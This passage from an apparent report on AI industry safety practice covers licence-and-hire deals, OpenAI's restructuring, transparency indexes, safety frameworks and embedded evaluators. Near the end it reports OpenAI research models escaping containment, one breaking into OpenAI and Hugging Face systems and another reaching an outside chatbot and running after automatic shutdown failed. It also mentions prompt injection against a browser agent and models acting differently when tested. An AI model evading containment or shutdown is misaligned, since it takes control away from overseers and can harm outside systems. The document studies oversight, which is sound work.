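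The same scientists therefore released through a start-up much the same technology that Google had held back. This fits poorly with the carried-norms view, since the caution at Google had come from the company. It also supports the idea that an established company has more to lose, although Google released its own chatbot in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT showed how much demand there was.

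In August 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's technology, and much of the money went to buying out the company's investors. Shazeer, De Freitas and about 30 of the company's roughly 130 employees joined Google. Character.AI continued under its former top lawyer and increasingly relied on other developers' models. Deals like this have become common in AI. They can give a large company most of what it wants from a start-up, and let the start-up's investors cash out, without an acquisition.

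| Type of deal | Staff | Records | Liability for earlier harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase of the company's shares | Keep the same employer, under a new owner | Stay with the company | Stays with the company, which the buyer now owns |
| Purchase of its assets | The buyer chooses whom to hire | The buyer gets what the contract lists | Usually stays with the seller, with some exceptions |
| Licence-and-hire | The licensee hires the people it wants | Mostly stay with the old company | Stays with the old company, unless the licensee was itself involved |
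| Change of legal form | Stay | Stay | Continues |

Competition authorities have had trouble classifying these deals. American rules on advance notice cover purchases of shares and assets, which generally don't include non-exclusive licences. In 2024 Britain's competition authority decided that a similar deal between Microsoft and the start-up Inflection counted as a merger, but allowed it to go ahead. The same gap exists in medicine, where licences and research agreements made up about 70% of the 89 deals that Buccirossi and colleagues thought deserved a closer look.

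For safety, the main difference between a licence-and-hire deal and an acquisition is that the start-up keeps its users, complaints and unfinished safety work instead of passing them to the buyer. It may also have just lost the people who best understood its models.

A 14-year-old boy in Florida who had used Character.AI heavily died by suicide in February 2024, six months before the deal. His mother sued the company, both founders and Google that October. Google replied that the two companies were separate. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims go ahead, including some against Google over its alleged part in developing the technology and supporting the start-up. Other families sued too, and in January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several of the cases. The deal's structure did not keep Google out of court, but the claims against Google depended on more than the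 licence. The deal also can't explain the faults the mother alleged, because her son died before it was made.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. TechSpot reported in November that forty-two attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats. In early December the company said that a buyer had won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. The buyer would receive user data, except the accounts and data of users under 18. This exclusion protects the children's privacy, but researchers would need those chats to study how the product had harmed minors. People with claims against a bankrupt company usually have to seek payment from whatever money is left, and a buyer at such an auction can often take the business free of those claims.

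### OpenAI's change of structure

OpenAI reorganised without being sold. It began in 2015 as a non-profit, and in 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money but limited their returns. The non-profit's board controlled the company and had a duty to the non-profit's mission of making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

In November 2023 the board used this control to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. A law firm's review later concluded that the dismissal had not been about the safety of OpenAI's products. The episode still shows that legal control may have little effect when almost all the staff can leave together. Many employees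 would also soon be able to sell shares they owned, so their interests were partly financial.

In May 2024 both leaders of OpenAI's team working on how to control future, more capable AI resigned, and the company disbanded the team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI's legal form did not change until October 2025, so the change cannot have caused the resignations, but the company was already growing quickly and raising large sums.

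Under the new structure, OpenAI's non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. The directors of such a company must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, and they generally need to hold at least 2% of the shares, so a user who thinks the company has neglected safety can't use it to sue.

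The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, obtained stronger terms in return for not opposing the change. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security matters, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to hold back a model, in addition to the company's own safety framework.

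Staff, records and legal responsibilities largely carried over when OpenAI restructured. For instance, the lawsuit that Adam Raine's parents had filed against the company in August 2025 continued. Raine, who was 16, had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before his death. OpenAI's commitments are public, unlike the agreement between Google and DeepMind, and state officials can try to hold the company to them.

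The weak point of these powers is that, when the new structure began, every Foundation director except one also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who chairs the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as an observer. Delaware gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who were not on the company's board.

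## What AI developers publish and document since research moved into companies

OpenAI's commitments to its Foundation are public, but most of the daily work of testing AI models is not. Anyone studying how AI developers check their products has to start with what the developers choose to publish, which several research groups now count systematically.

### Two counts of AI agents

The most direct comparison between universities and companies covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks, such as operating a web browser or writing and running code, with little human involvement. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) lists 67 agents that were available at the end of 2024, 49 built by companies and 18 by university groups. For each agent, the researchers filled in a card of 33 fields from public information, then asked the developer to correct it.

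University groups had released the code for 16 of their 18 agents, and companies had released it for 17 of their 49. Part of this gap arises because the researchers listed an agent only if it was open source or in use as a product. Few university groups sell products, so a university agent with unreleased code would rarely have qualified.

Developers published safety information much less often than code. Of the 67 agents, 13 had a public safety policy, five had public results from the developer's own safety tests, and six had public results from outside testers. Most of the agents with formal safety tests came from a few large companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, although universities were better at letting others see how an agent works.

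Openness and safety testing serve different purposes. Suppose a university group publishes all the code for an agent that books travel, but never checks whether a malicious web page can trick it into sending someone the user's card details. Anybody could run that check, but perhaps nobody does. Now suppose a company tries the same trick on its own agent 1,000 times, reports that it worked 30 times and keeps the code secret. Its customers learn something useful about the risk, but they have to trust the company's count. The company's agent is better validated, even though the university's is better documented. Publishing the code also helps attackers study the agent.

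Only 36% of developers replied to Casper and colleagues, so some may have run tests the researchers never heard about. The university agents were also typically simpler. A group that releases a research prototype has less reason to test it for harm than a company with many customers does.

A year later, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covered 30 widely used agents in more depth. These were prominent products, so the index can't be used to compare companies with universities, and because the selection changed, the two indexes can't show a trend. The new index had eight safety fields for each agent, or 240 in all, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of them. Safety fields made up less than a fifth of the index's fields but more than half of its blanks. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight, while the agents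 from Manus and Moonshot AI had information in one each.

Only four of the 30 agents had their own system cards: Claude Code, ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Most of the others ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which publish safety tests of their models. But these tests can miss faults that appear only when a company gives the model a memory, a browser and permission to act. In 2025, security researchers found several ways for a malicious web page to feed commands to Comet, Perplexity's browser agent. Perplexity had published research on preventing such attacks, but Staufer and colleagues found no published safety tests of Comet itself.

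Safety fields were most often blank for platforms on which businesses build their own agents: 66% were empty, compared with 44% for chat assistants. The platform's owner and the business building the agent share responsibility, but the owner can't foresee every use and the business can't inspect the underlying model. Each may assume that the other has done the testing.

### A score for transparency

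*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rates companies instead of products, using 100 indicators worth one point each. Thirty-four cover what goes into a model, such as training data, labour and computing power. Thirty cover the model itself, including its abilities and the tests of its risks. The other 36 cover what happens after release, such as how many people use the model and how the company reports misuse.

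Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator, agreeing 89% of the time and settling the rest by discussion. The companies could then dispute their scores or disclose more, which raised the average by almost ten points. Companies earn points only for disclosure, so one that publishes alarming test results scores as well as one that publishes reassuring ones.

| Edition | Companies scored | Where the information came from | Indicators | Average score | Highest score |
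|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Researchers' search of public material | Original 100 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | Reports that the companies wrote | Same 100 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Reports from 7 companies, researchers' search for 6 | 55 new, 36 revised, 9 unchanged | 40.69 | 95 |

Much of the 2024 rise came from a change of method that let companies include previously unpublished information in their reports. On average, they did so for 16.6 indicators. The 2025 fall is harder to interpret because half as many companies agreed to write reports and the researchers made many indicators stricter. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point for a description of its model's abilities that was too vague to be useful.

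The index added new companies in 2025, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, and all three scored below the average. Leaving them out raises the 2025 average only to about 46. OpenAI and Meta wrote reports in both years, and their scores still fell by 14 and 29 points. Amazon also wrote reports in both years and faced the same stricter indicators, but it lost only two points. Some of the decline therefore probably reflects what particular companies decided to disclose. AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its 2024 model but did not do so in 2025.

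IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each, so companies have a lot of freedom over what they disclose. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. This matches weak evidence from digital health, where start-ups that sold to employers had more trials and FDA applications than those that sold to consumers. Business customers may ask harder questions, although Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses and scored only 39. The other large American developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) also finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a very high one.

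None of the 13 companies disclosed enough about how much a model's training data overlapped with its test data. Kapoor and Narayanan found this problem, called leakage, in hundreds of scientific papers, and Kapoor also worked on the transparency index. Outsiders could find the errors in those papers when they had the data and code. They can seldom get these for a commercial model, so a company's published test scores may be too high without outsiders being able to show it.

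The index leaves out universities and non-profit developers, so it can't show whether they would have disclosed more. Stanford HAI's count of training code releases covers every kind of developer. Training code is the software that turns data into a finished model. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code and made the code open source for only four. In 2020, the number of models released without training code was about the same as the number with open-source code. Companies now build nearly all notable models, so the decline in openness coincided with the move out of universities. But models also became much more expensive and valuable over the same years, which would have given any owner a reason for secrecy.

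In a separate ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis, which Stanford HAI reproduces, only two models earned any points for openness about pre-training data, the material from which a model first learns. They were Olmo 3, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, and K2 Think, from a university in Abu Dhabi. This hints that ownership affects openness, which would support the erosion view on documentation, but two models are very few, and developers outside the commercial race have fewer secrets worth protecting.

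### Who publishes research on safety

Published papers cover a longer period than these indexes and include work from universities. In *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024, revised January 2026), Ahmed, Das and colleagues counted papers on the ethical, social and legal side of AI, which they call "responsible AI". They found 519 companies that had published AI research between 2010 and 2022, of which only 34.5% had published anything on responsible AI.

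The 100 companies with the most AI papers published less on responsible AI, in proportion to their other AI research, than 100 leading universities did. This held for three different methods of sorting the papers. But IBM, Google and Microsoft did about as much responsible AI research as elite universities. Of the 50 most-cited papers from three leading responsible AI conferences, half had at least one author from industry.

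The main sorting software was trained to recognise responsible AI research using those same three conferences, which concentrate on subjects such as fairness and accountability. It may therefore have classed research on controlling a model's behaviour as ordinary AI research. The researchers also included only companies with an AI patent and only peer-reviewed papers, so they would have missed young companies without patents and research that companies only posted online. The data stop in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out.

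Strauss and colleagues used a broader definition of safety and found that a slightly larger share of company papers than university papers dealt with it. The two studies are compatible because companies and universities tend to study different parts of safety. In the papers Strauss and colleagues collected, companies wrote mostly about testing and alignment, which means training a model to behave as its developer intends. Research on ethics and bias had become almost entirely a university subject.

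Some of the gaps are hard to defend for either companies or universities. Only four papers in the collection dealt with moderation and filtering, although companies rely on these to block harmful content in their products. After adjustment for shared authorship, six company papers and 16 university papers studied topics such as persuasion and flattery. None of them examined addiction or emotional attachment to a chatbot, which was central to the lawsuits against Character.AI. Universities find this hard to study because the companies hold most of the records of real conversations.

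Companies published relatively many papers on accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors. They published 24 to the universities' 28, though universities published more than twice as many papers overall. Customers notice a wrong answer and may stop paying, so the discipline view predicts that companies would work hardest on accuracy. These subject counts are rough because they come from searches for particular words in titles and abstracts.

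Both groups also neglected what happens after release. Strauss and colleagues estimated that only 15% to 35% of the papers on testing dealt substantively with models in real use, with similar proportions at companies and universities. The move into companies therefore does not fully explain the shortage of such research, though companies' control of the data makes it harder to correct.

### Tests that stay inside the company

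The number of papers a company publishes is a poor measure of how much safety work it does, because a company that stopped publishing but kept testing would look the same as one that had lost interest. Strauss and colleagues found signs that publication fell between 2023 and 2024, with an especially steep drop at Google DeepMind, and they cite press reports that the company might be holding research back from competitors.

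The same difficulty affects benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models. Stanford HAI checked which results developers had reported for seven leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Almost all the developers had published scores on the usual tests of ability. But the developers had reported only five of the 63 possible results on nine benchmarks of safety and responsibility, which cover matters such as bias, resistance to misuse and the ability to manipulate people. Anthropic was the only company to report more than two of these results for a single model.

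According to Stanford HAI, the companies run their own safety tests and have people attack their models, but they seldom report the results in a form that allows comparison. This is partly understandable. A fairness measure that suits a hiring tool may be useless for a medical one, so a standard test can't cover every case. That reason is weaker for tests of whether users can talk a model out of its safeguards, since these apply to nearly every chatbot.

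Companies may also choose which work to publish. Ahmed and colleagues raise this possibility to explain why some companies looked better when the count gave more weight to heavily cited papers. The published record could therefore understate the amount of safety work and overstate its quality. In medicine, Goldacre and colleagues could measure how many results were missing because the European register listed completed trials whose results were due. No such list exists for the safety tests that AI companies begin, so nobody can tell what share of the results they publish, or whether bad results are more likely to go unpublished.

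Only five of 67 agents had public results from internal safety tests. The other 62 may also have been tested, but outsiders could learn nothing from those tests. A rival building a similar agent will have to discover the same faults for itself, much as a laboratory might spend two years on a compound that another company has quietly dropped.

### Principles as a way to recruit

Many AI companies publish general principles, such as promises to be fair, protect privacy and keep people in control. Ahmed and Jia (2024) argue in *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices* that companies do this partly to attract scientists. They looked for such principles at more than 8,700 companies, found 125 sets from 2018 to 2022, and compared them with the companies' job advertisements, patents and research papers.

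A one-unit increase in a company's advertising for AI researchers was associated with 22% higher odds of having principles. Since only about 1.4% of the companies had any, that would raise a typical company's chance to about 1.7%. The association came mainly from deep learning, the branch of AI where skilled researchers were scarcest. The odds were also higher where a company's scientists worked more with universities (28%) or had earned their doctorates in departments that published a lot on responsible AI (19%). The number of AI patents made no difference. Ahmed and Jia take this as a sign that the pressure came from scientists who do research rather than inventors who apply it.

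This is some of the best evidence for the carried-norms view in AI, because it links the scientists' university training to their employers' later promises. It extends Stern's finding that biologists would give up pay for the freedom to publish. But companies that recruit many AI researchers also tend to be famous, which brings attention from journalists and politicians. The study can't fully separate that outside pressure from pressure by the scientists themselves.

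The principles were also nearly identical. Scientists in different companies may want the same things, but the wording would also be similar if companies were copying a text that committed them to little. A better test of a principle is whether a company gives something up for it. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon contract and cited its new AI principles as a reason. Employees had been protesting against an earlier military project. Google also lacked some of the certifications the contract required, so it may have given up less than it seemed to.

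In 2025 Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance after less than seven years, and the employees who had pressed for it could not make the company keep it. Ahmed and Jia also note that many companies cut their AI ethics teams during layoffs, when staff usually have less bargaining power. This evidence suggests that scientists can get a company to make a promise when they are scarce, but that the promise is less secure if they become less scarce.

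Ahmed and colleagues searched patent citations for an effect on products and found that companies' patents seldom cited responsible AI research. This is weak evidence that the research went unused, because a company can test its model for bias without inventing anything to patent. The survey of start-ups by Bessen, Impink and Seamans is better evidence because it asked about actions that cost money. It suggests that principles alone were not enough.

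### When documentation becomes a ritual

A company can write a document because somebody expects one and learn nothing from doing so. Casper and colleagues feared that their own index might encourage this, because developers could fill the safety fields with "perfunctory, selective disclosure". This was partly why they didn't rank the developers.

Staufer and colleagues describe a related problem as a weaker form of "safety-washing", in which companies publish broad statements about safety but withhold the results needed to judge the risk. Half of the 30 agents came with a reference to a safety framework, a company's published rules on dangerous abilities, but only five had public results from internal safety tests. HubSpot, which sells business software, had an outside firm try to break into its agent platform but published neither the method nor the results, so customers can't tell whether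 the platform passed.

One sign that a safety document is useful rather than a ritual is that a reader could use it to prove the company wrong. Nobody can disprove a statement that a company takes safety seriously. But if a company reports that an attack worked 30 times in 1,000 and publishes the attacks, other people can try them. Wan and colleagues give separate points for this, which a company earns only by releasing the code and prompts behind its tests. Medical device makers have a further reason to keep honest records, because an FDA inspector can compare the design file with the product, whereas most people who read a system card have nothing to compare it with.

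Even documents that companies write for show can have some use. Several companies set up internal procedures to collect information for the 2024 transparency index, which at least made someone responsible for asking other teams for it. Written records can also matter long after they are written. The UCSF notebooks helped show which plasmid was used for the insulin paper, but only because the laboratory had kept them and a patent suit brought them into court.

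## How frontier AI companies test their models and keep their own rules

A safety framework ties a particular test for a dangerous ability to a particular decision, so an outsider could use it more easily than any other document an AI company publishes to prove the company wrong. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that it came up with the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first framework that September.

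### From a dangerous ability to a decision

A company first names an ability that could lead to severe harm. The three most common are helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks and automating AI research. The company then sets a threshold for how much of the ability would be too much. OpenAI uses two thresholds. For biological weapons, a model reaches "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, and "Critical" if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

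Next, the company tests the model. Testers have to draw out the most the model can do, which companies call elicitation, because a poor result may only mean that the testing was clumsy. One kind of test is an uplift trial, which compares people who can use the model with people who can't. Suppose 50 volunteers with basic biology training plan a laboratory procedure using only the web, and 50 others also use the model. Experts consider five of the plans from the first group workable, and 15 from the second. The success rate is three times as high with the model, but OpenAI's definition requires "meaningful" help without giving a number, so its staff have to decide whether tripling is enough.

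If the model crosses the threshold, the company has to add safeguards. Security measures keep thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Deployment measures, such as filters, limit what users can get from the model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with High capability needs safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability needs them during development as well.

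At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The leaders would lose the most from a delay, and they make the first decision, although the committee can hold back a model's release.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI judged that its Astra model might warrant a Critical rating for cyberattack capability, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It began moving work on the model into more secure systems, which put many training and testing jobs on hold. OpenAI confirmed the rating, its first at that level, in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person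 guiding each step. Later that month, OpenAI decided not to release an updated version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

### Twelve companies and no universities

At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had not, including the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai. All twelve companies with frameworks describe safeguards for released models, but only nine set thresholds for dangerous abilities, eight explain when they would stop developing a model, and seven commit to drawing out a model's full ability in tests.

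University laboratories had rules for experiments on people and dangerous microbes, but none that matched precautions to what an AI model could do, and few of their models were capable enough to need such rules. The nearest university precedent is the NIH's guidelines for recombinant DNA, but a government funder wrote and enforced those, whereas AI companies wrote their own safety frameworks and mostly judge for themselves whether they have followed them. The view that safety practices erode when research moves to companies therefore fits this case badly, because universities had no such frameworks for companies to weaken.

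### What companies can show

In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments on AI safety from 15 companies, and Apple signed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They scored each company using what it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

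A zero meant that the researchers had not found enough public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company with good defences against theft may sensibly refuse to describe them. Some signatories also hardly develop models, so they had few weights to protect. On the other hand, the researchers accepted companies' own accounts of what they had done. The 53% therefore measures publicly documented compliance, and the true rate could be higher or lower.

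In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the promises in the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have reached 54%, so most of the companies could have promised far more by adopting practices already in other companies' frameworks.

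The weakest parts were those that would let an outsider show that a company had broken its commitments. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Scores would probably be low for any young industry, and the raters used criteria that some of them had helped to develop. They also rated only what companies had written down, and a company can do more or less than that.

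### When a rule gets in the way of a release

*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written by Brittney Gallagher for the Midas Project, a watchdog group, collects cases in which companies appear to have done less than they committed to. The clearest case is Elon Musk's company xAI. In August 2025 xAI published a framework saying it would not deploy a model that gave dishonest answers more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that had answered dishonestly 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which had scored 49%, just under the limit.

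Gallagher describes the 49% as a rate of honesty, but xAI's own document on the model gives it as the rate of dishonesty, which is why the model fell just inside the limit. xAI's framework also gave the company more room than the story suggests. In a passage that METR quotes, xAI says it "may utilize" its thresholds and procedures to manage risk. So either xAI broke its rule or the rule was never fully binding. In both cases the limit gave users little protection, because a model that passes with 49% is hardly more trustworthy than one that fails with 51%.

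OpenAI's case was a dispute over the wording of its framework. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cyberattacks. Gallagher argues that the rating should have triggered safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside commentators, one of them a former OpenAI employee, found the framework unambiguous.

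The same month, Google released an updated version of its Deep Think system that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said the older model's evaluations applied, then said Google had run additional ones. Google did not publish the additional evaluations at the time.

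Gallagher's group looks for violations, so these cases can't show how often companies keep their rules. But in each case the company interpreted its own rule after its product was ready, and nobody outside the company could settle the dispute before release. A device maker that disagrees with the FDA about a requirement has to resolve the disagreement before selling the device.

### Grades and ownership

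The broadest comparison of frontier AI companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which appears twice a year. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, whistleblowing and safety frameworks. Seven reviewers, six of them university academics, graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged the grades. A score of 4.0 is an A, 2.0 a C and 0 an F.

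The table also shows each company's owner or main source of money at the time, whether it had published a safety framework, and whether it had answered the institute's survey.

| Company | Grade (score) | Owner or funding | Framework | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | Public benefit corporation, funded by investors | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | Public benefit corporation, funded by investors | Yes | Yes |
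| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | Alphabet, a listed company | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | Listed company | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | Listed company, originally a Tsinghua University spin-out | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | Alibaba, a listed company | No | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | SpaceX, from February 2026 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | Founded and financed by a Chinese hedge fund | No | No |
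| Mistral | F (0.33) | Funded by investors | No | No |

Neither ownership nor funding predicts the grades. Companies that depend on investors' money came first, second and last. Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba can pay for safety work out of profits, but all three scored lower than Anthropic and OpenAI. Wang and colleagues' top six was also mixed, with OpenAI, Anthropic and four large listed companies. A legal duty to serve a public purpose predicts the grades somewhat better, since the top two companies are both public benefit corporations. But company structure is one of the 37 indicators used for the grades, and people worried about AI risk founded both companies, which could explain the legal form as well as the grades.

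Whether a company answered the survey predicts its grade better than whether it published a framework. The five companies that answered have the five highest scores. xAI had a published framework and still failed, while two companies without one passed. Answering earns credit by itself and also gives the reviewers more evidence, so a company that tests its models well but discloses little would get a poor grade.

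The letters also exaggerate small differences. OpenAI fell from C+ in the previous edition to C, but its score was only 0.02 below the boundary. If one reviewer had graded it a step higher throughout, it would probably have kept its C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their weights, and that these companies' customers can add their own safety controls. That may explain a low grade for safeguards, but it doesn't explain Mistral's lack of a framework.

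The reviewers' criticisms are often more informative than the grades. The reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. They also found that Meta had a reasonable whistleblowing policy on paper but had enforced an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising the company. Researchers rarely get to see such a gap between documentation and risk culture.

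### The pledge to pause

Several early frameworks included a promise to stop development. Anthropic promised to pause if a model became dangerous before the right safeguards were ready, and Meta promised to stop developing a model if it could not reduce a critical risk. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do.

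Anthropic dropped its pledge in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its framework. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original version, said another reason was that the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities, because any other conclusion would have meant a ruinous delay. He did not think Anthropic had given in to that pressure.

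Karnofsky argues that people who run a test find it harder to be honest when a bad result has serious consequences for them. The same argument applies to drug companies that pay managers bonuses for moving drugs forward. It supports two opposite remedies. A company can make the consequences of a bad result less severe, as Anthropic did, or give the test to someone who isn't hurt by the delay.

In April 2025, OpenAI changed its framework and announced that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, and it would keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's framework has a similar condition. It treats some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do little good if only one company adopts them.

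A reasonable argument for these conditions is that if one careful company stops while four others carry on, the danger from those four remains, and the careful company loses customers and influence over the technology. But a company whose promise depends on its rivals can loosen its rules whenever a rival does, and the rival can then cite that change as a reason to loosen further. Stelling and colleagues warned that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry in this way.

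By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of a joint pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together under terms each could verify. Neither company offered to stop first. The companies also keep revising their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's after 3.0, three of them from April and May 2026. Each change may be reasonable, but such frequent revision makes it hard to hold a company to its promises.

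### Two pauses at OpenAI

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, an OpenAI research model got past the controls that kept it off the internet. It broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had never planned to release the model, so a framework focused on the release decision would have done little to contain it.

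In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. It expanded its monitoring of models in training, which uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Anthropic said that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

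On 20 September a model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network's filters and sent a question to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the new monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It decided not to resume training the model involved and planned to start a new one.

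During the pause, OpenAI set out guidelines for safety cases in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Makers of aircraft and nuclear plants already use them. Under a typical framework, a company adds safeguards if its tests find a danger, but with a safety case it must first argue that going ahead is safe. OpenAI thinks some kind of structured safety document should be compulsory before any frontier reinforcement learning continues, but it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI models are too unpredictable for the rigour of aviation.

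In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described what the company had changed. According to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. OpenAI trains its frontier models without internet access, and a central control can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. Any employee can propose that the company publish an incident, and if people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. This rule is relevant to risk culture, though its value depends on whether employees use it.

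Both pauses were short, and most of what is known about them comes from OpenAI. They followed a break-in at another company that led to a Senate investigation, so they don't show that OpenAI would have stopped without outside pressure. Still, no law required them, and OpenAI lost weeks of work while its rivals continued. The wording of a framework is a poor guide to what a company will do, since OpenAI had weakened its written pledge a year before it paused, while xAI released a model that exceeded its own clear written limit.

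### Outside testers inside the company

Until recently, outside testers usually saw a model only when it was finished, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, points out that the Hugging Face break-in happened much earlier in development. Testing a finished model also doesn't reveal whether the company's monitors cover everything or how its staff respond to an alarm. And a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

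In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. It compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks, though those examiners have a regulator's legal powers and METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

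OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire), each with an agreed subject. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay to review how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

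NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the arrangement appeared much more restrictive than Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that it fell short, but praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them.

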